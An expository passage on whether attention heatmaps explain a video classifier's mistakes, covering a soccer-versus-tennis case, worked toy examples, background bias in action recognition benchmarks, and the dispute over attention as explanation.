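Sharma and colleagues do not make this whole argument, but they write that the model learns a glimpse on the legs "in order to classify this video clip correctly", which suggests that attention to the legs was necessary, not just sufficient.

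The four observations hold if we count the changed contents of the memory as an effect of the changed glimpses. They show that changing the glimpses can change the answer on this clip, because the search could adjust nothing else. They also show that the frozen classifier can give the right label from at least one sequence of glimpses. The image network had therefore kept enough information to distinguish this clip from tennis, and the later layers could use it without retraining.

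The two conclusions are instead about why the model gave the wrong answer in its original run. Fixing a fault does not show what caused it, just as curing a headache with aspirin does not show that a lack of aspirin caused the headache.

### Two models with the same published results

A small example shows how the published results could come from a model that does not need the line. The frame has three regions: a boundary line, a patch of grass and the player's legs. Each region's margin is the score for tennis minus the score for juggling when that region has all the attention. The margin is +0.1 for the line, +2 for the grass and −3 for the legs, so only the legs favour juggling. To keep the arithmetic simple, the classifier has no memory, and the margin for a glimpse is the attention-weighted average of the three.

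The trained model gives the line 0.7 of its attention, the grass 0.2 and the legs 0.1. The margin is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.17, so the model answers tennis. If we delete the line and rescale the other two weights to sum to one, the margin rises to +0.33, so the model favours tennis more strongly without the line. Yet the heatmap is brightest on the line, and most people would blame the line for the mistake.

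With a random glimpse weighted 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, the score is +0.18, so the answer is still tennis. Moving most of the attention to the legs changes the answer to juggling. Sharma and colleagues reported the same three answers.

Now suppose that a second model has a margin of +3 for the line and +0.1 for the grass, with the legs still at −3. It also gives the three published answers, but its mistake does depend on the line:

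| Attention on line, grass, legs | First model (margins +0.1, +2, −3) | Second model (margins +3, +0.1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained: 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | +0.17, tennis | +1.82, tennis |
| Random: 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | +0.18, tennis | +0.20, tennis |
| On the legs: 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | −1.69, juggling | −1.78, juggling |
| Line deleted: 0, 0.67, 0.33 | +0.33, tennis | −0.93, juggling |

Sharma and colleagues' results fit both a model that relied on the lines and one that did not. Only deleting the lines would distinguish the two, and Sharma and colleagues did not report a test of that kind.

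### Attention weight and contribution

The first model's heatmap is misleading because it shows attention weights instead of contributions. A region's contribution is its attention weight times the effect of its features on the score. In the trained glimpse, the line contributes 0.07 to the margin, the grass 0.40 and the legs −0.30. The line has more than three times the grass's weight but contributes less than a fifth as much. The heatmap also can't show that the legs count against tennis, because attention weights are never negative.

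The same thing happens in real models. BERT, a language model, gives large attention weights to a marker that separates two passages of text, yet earlier research had found that changing these weights did not affect its predictions of missing words. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained that attention is a weighted sum of vectors, so each vector's contribution depends on its length as well as its weight. For the separator, large weights tended to go with short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), and the marker added little.

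Direction matters too, because a long vector can point away from the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply the attention weight by the length of the vector relative to the output and by the cosine of the angle between the two. The product is negative when the vector points away from the output. They tested several measures of importance on four language models by removing the words each measure ranked highest and recording how much worse the models then predicted text. Their measure identified the important words best, and raw attention weights did worst. But it describes the output of a single attention layer, and the soccer question concerns a class score that several further layers produce.

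Some models that classify microscope slides of tissue are closer to the three-region example. They cut a slide into patches, give each patch an attention weight and average the patches' features. *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) derives a patch's contribution in such a model, which depends on both the patch's attention weight and the prediction from the patch itself. The contribution can be negative, as with the legs in the example.

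*GCE-MIL* (2026) measured the effect on accuracy across nine datasets and nine image networks. On average, removing the patches with the most attention changed the models' macro-F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, by only 0.033, while keeping only those patches lowered it by 0.078. The models therefore did better, on average, without their most attended patches than with those patches alone. Part of the reason is duplicate evidence. In one dataset, 73% of the slides had at least two separate sets of patches that were each sufficient for the prediction.

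### Did the mistake depend on the lines?

The random glimpse also gave "tennis swinging", which is evidence against blaming the model's focus on the lines. The lines may still have contributed, because some of their features entered the random glimpse and the starting memory. For example, the random glimpse of the second model in the table still has 0.30 of the attention on the line, and without that share the model would answer "juggling".

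Even removing the lines completely might not show whether they contributed to the original answer. The lines and the grass may each have been enough for the model to answer "tennis swinging", like the mouth and its reflection in the bathroom clip. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination. If so, the model would have given the same answer without the lines, even if they had contributed to it.

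### A search that aims at the right label

Sharma and colleagues gave the search the label to reach. Nobody has the right label when a model classifies a new clip, so the result does not show that the model could have corrected itself. A search with a known target and many attempts may also succeed whatever the clip shows.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, measured how much more accurate a frozen image classifier becomes when someone uses the right label to choose its view. They made 324 crops of each photograph, at 36 sizes and nine positions, and counted the photograph as correct if any crop gave the right label. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 rose from 75.75% to 96.78%. Guessing 324 different labels at random would include the right one for 32.4% of the photographs. With 200 labels,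 324 guesses could cover them all, and UCF-11 has only eleven, so finding a view that gives the right label for one clip is weak evidence by itself.

Still, different views of one image are not independent guesses, and choosing a view cannot produce just any label. Taesiri and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on an especially difficult collection with 200 labels. Guessing could have reached 100% there, but the best of 324 crops gave the right label for only 67% of the photographs. The soccer search had a similar limit, since it could not add features that were missing from the clip. (It was also more powerful than a choice among fixed crops, because it could follow the slope of the score.)

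Moving attention can sometimes correct an answer without any knowledge of the right label. In *InCue*, Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026) adjusted an offset on the image features in frozen models that answer questions about images. They did this to draw more attention to regions that already had some attention and that affected the model's uncertainty. With fixed settings, accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points.

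The gains were largest when the model's two best answers had nearly equal scores. On one test of small details, with each method at its best setting, Wu and colleagues reported that accuracy rose by 8.9 points over all questions and by 23.4 points on the third of questions where those scores were closest. The top two scores for the soccer clip may also have been close, but Sharma and colleagues do not give them. The comparison is limited because the offset changes the image features as well as the attention.

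The objective used in a search also affects how large the effect appears. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied experiments that copy part of a language model's internal state from one input to another. Researchers often train a method to find the part that changes the answer most. In one movie-review example, copying a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of copying the whole state instead of rewarding larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared.

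One recommendation is to compare a learned intervention with one that involves no learning. For the soccer clip, a person could put equal attention on the cells covering the player's legs. If the model then answered "soccer juggling", the correction would not depend on a special combination of weights that only a search could find.

### Other routes to the right answer

The published result shows one way to reach the right answer but not how many exist. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for such ways in ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into a seven-by-seven grid, like the one in the soccer model, and looked for small sets of cells that preserved at least 90% of a classifier's confidence with the rest blanked or blurred. Ten or fewer of the 49 cells were enough for 80% of the photographs.

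The widest search found just one set of cells for 79% of the photographs, and two or more sets with no cells in common for about 18%. When two sets could share a cell, the average rose to 4.5 sets per photograph. In the soccer clip, a glimpse of the ball or of the player's upper body might also have given the right label.

The search used only the score for juggling, with no information about where the legs were, and still ended on the part of the frame that a person would have chosen. This is evidence, from one clip, that the frozen classifier treats features from around the legs as a sign of juggling.

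It is not evidence about the lines, as the three-region example shows. If we slightly raise the score that goes into the softmax for region i, the margin changes at the rate

lᵢ(mᵢ − M)

where lᵢ is the region's attention weight, mᵢ is its own margin and M is the margin of the whole glimpse. In the first model's random glimpse, the rate is −0.02 for the line, +0.82 for the grass and −0.80 for the legs. To make juggling more likely, the search takes attention from the grass, gives it to the legs and hardly changes the softmax score for the line. In the second model, the rates are +0.84, −0.04 and −0.80, so the search takes attention from the line instead. Attention moves to the legs in both.

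### Glimpses the model would never produce

The search might also have found location weights that produce glimpses unlike any the model produces by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an optimised change to a language model's internal state can give the expected output through a dormant pathway, which has no effect in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that several common interventions push internal states outside their normal range, sometimes harmlessly, but sometimes in ways that can trigger dormant behaviour. If something similar happened in the soccer experiment, the corrected answer would be weak evidence of how the model normally recognises juggling.

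The soccer search was less prone to this problem. Each glimpse is a positively weighted average of 49 real feature vectors, so no feature can be stronger in the glimpse than in the cell where it is strongest. An abnormal state would have to come from an unusual mixture or sequence of glimpses. The small steps and early stop make extreme mixtures and sequences less likely, though the random starting point may already have been unusual.

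*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests how often optimised interventions use hidden pathways. Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four language models without changing the models' ordinary behaviour. They then trained interventions on the altered models in a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she". For the three kinds of pathway that make individual neurons behave abnormally, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the planted pathways.

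The results were more reassuring for the unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their usual range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, also unaltered, about 30% of the successes of one restricted type of intervention on a grammar task depended on abnormal activity. The check can also miss abnormal combinations of neurons that each stay within range. The soccer result is therefore worth checking for hidden pathways, though this evidence doesn't justify assuming that it is an artefact.

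### Looking in the right place is not enough

Another classification mistake in the same paper suggests that such a model needs more than better attention. Sharma and colleagues report that, in an HMDB-51 clip of a person kicking a ball, the model attended to where the action was happening but still answered "Somersault".

The attention map does not show what went wrong. The image network was trained on photographs, so its features may have captured the position of the body but not the kicking movement. The later layers may have learned too little about kicks, or features from the rest of the frame may have led to the wrong label. Sharma and colleagues do not report a location-only search on this clip. If a slight shift of attention had produced the right label, even this mistake would have been partly due to where the model looked.

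Recent models that answer questions about images make similar mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used images in which people had marked the evidence for the answer. The deeper layers of several models gave more attention to the marked regions than to the rest of the image, even when the models answered wrongly. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 failures of one model and found attention tightly focused on the right object in about 15% of them. For example, the model could attend only to a chair and still answer "no" when asked whether there was a chair.

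Wu and colleagues found several reasons why an answer can stay wrong after attention has moved to the right object. Sometimes the object was so small that the image features had already lost the necessary detail. Sometimes the model's learned associations outweighed the image, such as the association of fire hydrants with red. In other cases the right answer's score rose, but not enough to overtake the wrong answer's score, which had started too far ahead.

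Focused attention isn't always necessary either. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* reports scattered attention in about 22% of correct answers, most of them to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) calls finding the right evidence necessary but not sufficient for accuracy, which may be true of the models it studied, which read text from images.

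Even in the soccer clip, looking is hard to separate from recognising. If the first model in the example keeps its attention at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 but the margin of the grass is halved from +2 to +1, the total becomes −0.03 and the model answers juggling. This corrects the mistake by changing how the classifier scores grass, while the heatmap stays brightest on the line. Moving the attention also corrects it, so the success of one repair does not show where the fault was.

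### A stronger version of the test

A stronger experiment would begin with all 103 test videos that this version of the model misclassified, instead of a single example. For each video, the researchers would run the search from the trained location weights and from several random starting points. They would also penalise changes to the attention, by minimising

−Σₜ log pₜ(target) + β Σₜ ½ Σᵢ |lₜ(i) − lₜ*(i)|

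Here pₜ(target) is the probability of the chosen label at frame t, and lₜ*(i) is the trained model's original attention to cell i. The last sum measures how much of the attention in a frame has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) describes the reverse search, for attention that differs as much as possible while the prediction stays the same.)

The penalty would distinguish the two models in the three-region example. In the first model, moving about 3.5% of the attention from the grass to the legs is enough to change the answer, and the line keeps its weight of 0.7. In the second, the smallest correction moves just over 30% of the attention, all of it from the line.

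A correction that stays close to the original attention may still work through an abnormal mechanism. Liu and Chen found that common measures of distance from normal internal states were worse than chance at detecting successes through planted pathways in the "he" or "she" task. Penalizing abnormal activity in later layers worked better for unrestricted interventions in GPT-2, cutting the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. For the video model, researchers could similarly penalize memory contents that ordinary clips do not produce.

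The researchers would also need to run the search with wrong labels as targets. Each misclassified clip has ten labels besides the model's original answer, one right and nine wrong. They would record how often the search reached each label and how much attention it had to move. If all ten were equally easy to reach, the right label would need the smallest move in about 10 of the 103 clips, and rarely in 20 or more.

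This comparison has a weakness, because the right label may often be the classifier's second choice before the search begins, and some labels may be easy to reach from any clip. The researchers should also compare how easily the search reaches "soccer juggling" on misclassified juggling clips and on misclassified clips of other actions, with the two groups matched for that label's starting score.

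Some comparisons don't require a search. *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification* (2021) uses four kinds of substitute attention: random, uniform, reversed so that the brightest regions become the darkest, and shuffled between images. If uniform attention corrected the classification of a clip, the correction would not require focusing on the legs.

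To test whether the model relies on the original bright region, the researchers would set the attention on its cells to zero, rescale the rest and run the model again. They would do the same with other cells of equal total weight, and then with both groups together, in case either group alone was enough for the answer. They would also have to leave the removed cells out of the average used to set the starting memory. Neighbouring cells would still carry some information about the lines, which is one reason to test removing pixels as well.

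The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| The search reaches wrong labels as easily as the right one | Moving the attention can control the answer, but a success is no sign that the classifier recognised the action |
| Over many clips and starting points, the right label needs a much smaller move than wrong labels with similar starting scores | The classifier can recognise the action, but the original attention gave the evidence too little weight |
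| Removing the bright region changes the answer more often than removing other cells of equal weight | The model relied on the bright region |
| Removing either group of cells changes nothing, but removing both changes the answer | Either group was enough for the original answer |
| The search fails to reach the right label from any starting point, even without the penalties | The fault probably lies in the image features, the starting memory or the later layers |

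Several of these results could occur together. If a small move of the attention were enough to produce the right label and removing the lines changed nothing, the soccer model would resemble the first model in the example. Its attention would have given the legs too little weight, but the white lines would not have caused the mistake.

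## When the background predicts the action

Nobody has tested whether the white lines caused the "tennis swinging" mistake, but many experiments show that video classifiers in general rely heavily on the setting. In an early experiment on UCF101, *Human Action Recognition without Human* (2016), He, Shirakabe and colleagues took a classifier trained on ordinary videos and blacked out the centre of every frame, where the person usually is. The classifier still classified 47.42% of the test videos correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing. It classified 56.91% correctly with only the centre visible and 84.30% with whole frames.

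The mask was crude and left part of a person visible around the black area in 1,114 of the 3,783 test videos. But even if the classifier got every one of those videos right because of the visible people, the remaining videos would contribute 18 of the 47 points.

### Why the setting is easy to learn

Background bias is a classifier's tendency to predict the action that usually occurs in a setting, whatever the person is doing. The classifier learns this from training videos, in which tennis clips show courts and skiing clips show snow. The training loss falls whenever the classifier gives the correct label a higher probability, whether it relied on the player's swing or the net.

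Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, measure the link between a scene s and an action a by comparing how common the action is in that scene with how common it is overall:

PMI(s, a) = log [P(a | s) / P(a)]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Suppose one in eleven training clips shows tennis, but nine in ten clips with a court do. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 9.9, so a feature that detects courts makes "tennis swinging" almost ten times as likely before the model uses any information about the player.

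The setting is also easier to detect than the movement because it stays in view for the whole clip, while a swing may last a few frames. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (Zhu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) gives this as one reason why models trained to describe videos in detail often get the place right and the action wrong. The 2015 attention model may also favour settings because its image network learned from photographs, which show courts and snow but no movement.

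A test set from the same source usually has the same link between settings and labels, so ordinary accuracy does not reveal the habit.

### Training a classifier that has never received a person

In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) measured both how much a trained classifier uses the setting and how much any classifier could learn from it. They used Kinetics, a dataset of about 300,000 clips with 400 action labels, and painted a grey box over every person their software detected. The accuracy of a convolutional network trained on ordinary clips fell from 74.5% to 38.7% when it was tested on the masked ones.

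They then trained a new network on masked clips only. It labelled 65.7% of ordinary clips correctly, although no people were visible in its training clips. Masking raised accuracy for some actions, from 62% to 72% on "long jump" and from 68.1% to 76.6% on "driving tractor".

A third network trained on the opposite clips, with everything outside the boxes masked, and reached 65.3% accuracy on such clips. The network trained without people reached 63.9% on clips without people. These figures add up to 129.2%, so both networks must have been right on at least 29% of clips, averaged over the labels. For those clips, as in the toothbrushing example, the people alone and the background alone were each enough for a network to give the right answer.

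The boxes do not cleanly separate a person from a setting, though. Weinzaepfel and Rogez point out that the box around a slalom skier still contains a lot of snow. A grey box also shows how large the person is and how they move across the frame.

### Putting the person in the wrong place

Masking removes one source of evidence, while a swap test makes the two compete. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, built one called HAT Action Swap. Their software makes each test clip in four steps:

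1. Cut the outline of the person out of a clip of action A.
2. Pick a clip of a different action, B.
3. Erase the people from clip B and fill the holes with invented background.
4. Paste the person from clip A into the emptied clip B.

The test then counts how often a classifier predicts A, the person's action, and how often it predicts B, the background's action. Chung and colleagues ran it on 74 classifiers trained on Kinetics. On average, the classifiers predicted A for 16.8% of the swaps and B for 29.5%. More than half of the predictions were some other action, so A predictions can fall without B predictions rising.

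To check whether the pasting itself lowers accuracy, Chung and colleagues also pasted people into other clips of the same action. SlowFast, one of the stronger networks, was right on 69.6% of those clips, compared with 78.1% on the original test set. When the background came from a randomly chosen different action, it named the person's action in only 18.2% of clips. The mismatched background therefore lowered accuracy far more than the pasting did.

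The test treats anything a person holds as background, so a person drinking coffee appears without the mug, and the emptied clip B may still contain the objects that people used there. A "background" answer can therefore come from an object, such as a mug or a pineapple, rather than from the room.

*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) renders the same animated actions in an autumn park, a grey plaza and a stadium, which avoids cutting and pasting. The best accuracy among five models was similar in all three scenes for jogging and cartwheels, but varied widely for golf and celebrating. The park made models more likely to predict a few labels, such as golf, regardless of the movement.

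### Mimed actions

Clips of people miming provide a version of the swap test without synthetic video. Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 such clips, covering 50 of the Kinetics actions, in a dataset called Mimetics. In one clip, soccer players celebrate a goal by pretending to bowl, and the classifier labels it "shooting goal (soccer)". In another, someone plays an imaginary piano on a covered table that looks like a massage table, and the classifier labels it "massage back".

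Their convolutional network got 8.6% of the mimed clips right, averaged over the actions. A network that used only features of body pose got 14.2%, even though it was far worse than the convolutional network on ordinary Kinetics clips, where it got 32.8%.

Background bias does not explain all of the failures, because mimed actions lack their usual objects as well as their usual settings, and mime artists exaggerate. On clips of mime artists, the pose network fell to 5.4%, about the same as the convolutional network. Still, Chung and colleagues found that classifiers with better results on Mimetics also tended to name the person's action more often in swaps, which suggests that the swap test measures something real despite being artificial.

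*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025) tested people and models on multiple-choice questions about real and mimed actions. Both were nearly perfect on real actions. On mimed actions, human accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, while the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got just over half right.

### Larger models and more frames

In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) used the swap test to compare three types of model. Slow-Only is a convolutional video classifier. CLIP and SigLIP2 match a single image to a text label, so they received only the middle frame of each clip. InternVL3 is a video-language model, which answers questions about a video in words. Zhou and colleagues gave it five choices: the person's action, the action associated with the background and three random others. They tested the other models both with and without the five-choice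 format.

| Model and format | Person's action (%) | Background's action (%) | Other answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only, 400 labels | 11.71 | 26.24 | 62.05 |
| CLIP, 400 labels | 4.32 | 15.07 | 80.61 |
| SigLIP2, 400 labels | 4.06 | 20.01 | 75.93 |
| Slow-Only, five choices | 35.81 | 55.41 | 8.78 |
| CLIP, five choices | 29.25 | 53.66 | 17.09 |
| SigLIP2, five choices | 25.46 | 58.91 | 15.63 |
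| InternVL3-8B, five choices | 40.29 | 48.84 | 10.87 |
| InternVL3-78B, five choices | 45.73 | 48.39 | 5.88 |

Every model chose the background's action more often than the person's. InternVL3-78B, which has almost ten times as many parameters as InternVL3-8B, chose the person's action 5.4 points more often. But nearly all of that gain came from choosing the three random options less often, and the share of answers that followed the background hardly changed.

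With more frames, InternVL3 named the person's action more often and the action suggested by the background less often. A single frame can show a whole ice rink but only one moment of a movement. Chung and colleagues had found a similar but very small effect from training on more frames. One type of classifier kept 67.9% of its accuracy on clips without people when trained on eight frames per video, and 69.4% when trained on three.

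The strength of the bias also depends on the setting. When the background came from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP gave that label for 89.09% of the swaps. The figure was 69.39% for "ice skating" and zero for "playing clarinet", which people do in many places. It was 70.37% for "cutting pineapple", probably more because of the pineapple than the kitchen.

Changing the prompt can reduce background answers a little. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, another model that answers questions about images, what action each clip showed, and 51.40% of its answers followed the background. Telling it to consider only the background raised this to just 52.95%. Another model wrote 20 prompts, the best of which told GPT-4o mini to ignore where the video takes place. That prompt lowered background answers to 41.55% and raised answers that named the person's action from 39.14% to 46.70%.

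Newer models still make such mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested ten open video-language models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. They asked about actions that fit the scene but did not occur in the clip, and phrased each question in two opposite ways so that always answering "yes" would not help. As the absent action became more common in that type of scene, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 66.2% to 48.6%, slightly below the score for always answering "yes".

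Their results also suggest that distinctive settings do not always do the most harm. Among absent actions that were common in a scene, Qwen3-VL-8B was right about 66.6% of those with a strong specific link to the scene (a high PMI) and 41.7% of those with a weak one. Actions that happen everywhere, such as picking something up, were the hardest to rule out. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model needs less visual evidence to accept them. CLIP showed the opposite pattern in the swap test, but it had to choose one of 400 labels, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes-or-no questions.

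Relying less on the background would not by itself make a model good at recognising actions. In *No Place to Hide*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of videos with nearly the same background but different events in front of it, so the background could not be used to tell them apart. On yes-or-no questions, the best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.15%, while people scored 74.32%.

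### What it costs to reduce the bias

The simplest remedy is to remove the background before the classifier receives the clip. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only from scratch on 50 of the Kinetics actions, once with whole frames and once with only the outline of the person. In clips with swapped backgrounds, removing the background reduced the share of answers that matched the background from 23.42% to 2.09%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary clips from 49.93% to 23.46%.

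Both results are expected. A classifier that receives no background can only guess the background's action, and with 50 labels it would guess correctly 2% of the time. The loss of accuracy shows how much useful evidence the background contains. As Zhou and colleagues note, swimming is hard to distinguish from similar movements without the water.

They therefore tried to keep both sources. Two of their designs process the whole frame and the cut-out person in separate branches, and then either add the two sets of features or stack them. A third design multiplies the features at each position by

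(1 + α)M + (1 − α)(1 − M)

where M is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere, and the model sets α between −1 and 1. At α = 0.5, features on the person count three times as much as those on the background. At α = 1 the background disappears.

Zhou and colleagues also trained every design a second time with twice as many clips. The extra clips showed the same people pasted onto unrelated photographs of places. The arrows in the table lead from ordinary training to training with the extra clips.

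| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on ordinary clips (%) | Person's action in swaps (%) | Background's action in swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 49.93 → 46.56 | 9.62 → 14.73 | 23.42 → 14.41 |
| Person only | 23.46 → 23.26 | 23.34 → 21.89 | 2.09 → 2.17 |
| Two branches, added | 52.15 → 39.72 | 12.76 → 24.27 | 20.36 → 7.65 |
| Two branches, stacked | 51.51 → 42.98 | 12.80 → 23.18 | 19.80 → 8.57 |
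| Weighted by α | 52.03 → 23.86 | 12.80 → 22.54 | 19.64 → 1.85 |

With ordinary training, the designs that keep both sources raised accuracy by about two points and cut background answers by three or four. Training with the extra clips had a much larger effect but lowered accuracy on ordinary clips. The α design scored almost the same as the classifier that receives only the person, so it had probably learned to set α close to 1. The stacked design had a better tradeoff. It scored seven points lower than the original classifier on ordinary clips but named the person's action in swaps more than twice as often.

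Some of this gain may arise because the extra training clips, like the test clips, contain pasted figures. On Mimetics, which contains real videos, the extra clips raised the whole-frame classifier's accuracy only from 6.87% to 10.24%.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) applies the same idea to photographs. It reports better accuracy on the groups of images that a classifier handles worst, even when each kind of object always appears with the same kind of background in the original training images. It also notes that the new combinations of object and background can look unrealistic.

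Other methods try to separate the features inside the model without changing the pixels. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) trains two networks side by side. One receives ordinary clips. In one version of the method, the other receives clips with shuffled frames or one frame repeated, so it has to rely mostly on still appearance. The training penalises the first network when its features are statistically dependent on those of the second. An optional loss also penalises features that reveal the type of place.

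On UCF101, the version without the extra loss reduced answers matching the background in swaps from 32.7% to 25.7% and raised answers matching the person's action from 19.6% to 25.7%. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 91.3%. Results were worse on 32 Kinetics actions that people find hard to recognise when the frames are out of order. The version with the fewest background answers on these actions lost 11.4 points of ordinary accuracy, and its answers still matched the background almost twice as often as the person's action (27.5% against 15.0%). The extra loss reduced background answers on these Kinetics actions but not on UCF101.

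*MASH-VLM* (2025) similarly separates spatial from temporal information inside a video-language model. It tests the model on unusual pairings of action and scene, and on scenes with no people.

Whether this is worth the effort depends on where people will use the classifier. A tennis court is real evidence of tennis, so a system that sorts sports broadcasts might reasonably use it. A system that has to detect someone collapsing on a tennis court should not base its prediction on the court.

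### Reading a heatmap when the background predicts the action

Sharma and colleagues show clips that the model labelled correctly with its attention on the background, which is consistent with this. They explain that the camera is often so far away that the people are hard to make out, and that the model can then infer the action from something like a basketball court. That is a sensible guess about why the labels were right. But they also write that in some of these examples the model "appears to look everywhere", and a map spread over the whole frame gives little information about the court in particular. They didn't replace the court to see whether the label changed.

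Where the attention falls and what the model relies on are separate facts, so there are four combinations:

| | The answer depends on the background | The answer depends on the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention mostly on the background** | A distant basketball game: the map is bright on the court, and the label changes with the court. | The toothbrushing clip: the map is bright on the shower curtain, but the label depends on the mouth and its reflection. |
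| **Attention mostly on the person** | A skier: the map is bright on the body, but the snow in the same cells decides the label. | Basketball shots: the map is bright on the arms and torso, and their movement decides the label. |

The toothbrushing and skiing cases are invented, and the example of the distant basketball game depends on Sharma and colleagues' guess being correct. The basketball shots come from *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026), in which a classifier learned to distinguish three-pointers from free throws. Its heatmaps show which pixels affect the classifier's score and are not attention maps. They followed the rising arms and the release of the ball. Both shots happen on the same kind of court, so the court alone is a poor clue. The player's position on it could still help, and the heatmaps do not rule that out.

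The table doesn't support people's tendency to trust a map that highlights the person more than one that highlights the background. A map that highlights the lines of a soccer field may accurately show that the classifier is wrongly relying on the field to predict the action. The classifier may rely on the field just as much when the map highlights the player, and this is more dangerous because people are unlikely to check that map.

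The 2015 model's attention maps could easily fail to show that the classifier relies on the background. Even when all the attention is on the player, information about the field reaches the classifier through the starting memory and the wide area of the frame that each cell covers.

Chung and colleagues tested whether a heatmap that falls on a person shows that the classifier relies on the person. For one type of classifier, they mapped the activity in a late layer and counted how often the brightest point fell on the person. Across the Kinetics actions, this count was not strongly related to how often the classifier named the person's action in swaps. It depended mostly on how much of the frame the person filled (a correlation of 0.90), which makes sense because even a random point lands on a large person more often than on a small one. Anyone who judges an attention map by whether it falls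 on the person faces the same problem, although the maps in this test were not attention maps.

Heatmaps can also match behaviour. Weinzaepfel and Rogez drew class activation maps, which multiply the features at each position by their effect on a class score and so are closer to contributions than attention weights are. The maps were bright on the guitar and the bow for playing the guitar and archery, and on the hands and face for brushing teeth and smoking, where the object is tiny. These maps come from only four clips, but a separate test supports them. The same network did worse on mimed actions that normally involve a large object (6.7%) than on those that involve a small object or none (11.2%).

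Training a model to produce better attention makes its maps harder to use as evidence of what it relies on. Zhu and colleagues insert each action clip among unrelated background clips, so the model has to find the part that matches the description. But the action clip keeps its own background, so a skiing clip still shows snow. They then reward the model for attending to "action-relevant" parts of the video, defined as the quarter that received the most attention from the words of the correct description just before the update. If that attention was on the snow, the reward strengthens it. The full method, which also includes new training data, raised average accuracy on a test of fine movements by 3.01 points, but that gain does not show that the favoured parts contain the action.

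To find out where a particular clip belongs in the table, researchers could replace its background while holding the attention map fixed. In a soft attention model, a new background changes the memory and therefore the attention, so an ordinary swap changes both the background and where the model looks. Researchers could avoid this by storing the attention weights from the original clip and reusing them when they run the model with the new background. If the predicted label changes to match the new background even though the weight stays on the player, the model was relying on the setting in a way the map didn't show.

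They would also need to keep the background and replace the player. If the label stays the same after each replacement, the player and the background were each enough to produce it, and the clip fits neither column.

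## Different attention, same answer: the dispute over attention as explanation

The soccer search changed a model's answer by changing its attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace instead looked for attention in text classifiers that differed as much as possible from the original but left the answer unchanged. If such attention exists, a second heatmap, bright in other places, fits the answer as well as the first.

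### The search for different attention

Their models share the central step of the soccer classifier, an attention-weighted average. An encoder turns each word of a text into a vector, called its hidden state, and a final layer produces the answer from the weighted average of these vectors. In most of the experiments the encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text forwards and backwards, so each word's hidden state can hold information from the whole text.

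Jain and Wallace froze the trained model and adjusted the attention weights directly, one text at a time. They measured the change in the output by the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

With two labels, this is the change in the probability of either one. For the attention weights they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average m of the two:

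JSD(α, α̂) = ½ Σᵢ αᵢ log(αᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ α̂ᵢ log(α̂ᵢ/mᵢ)

The JSD is zero for identical weights. It reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets have no attended word in common. Starting from the original weights α̂, the search looks for k alternatives, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that maximise

Σₐ JSD(α⁽ᵃ⁾, α̂) + [1/(k(k − 1))] Σ JSD(α⁽ᵃ⁾, α⁽ᵇ⁾)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of alternatives and rewards them for differing from one another. No alternative may move the output by more than a limit ε, which was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for answering questions. (In practice, a heavy penalty replaced the strict limit.)

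"Attention is not Explanation" gives the example of a film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention heatmap highlighted "waste". A search for different attention weights that would barely change the model's output found a set that highlighted "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01. Anyone shown only the second heatmap would think the model had judged the film by the word "was".

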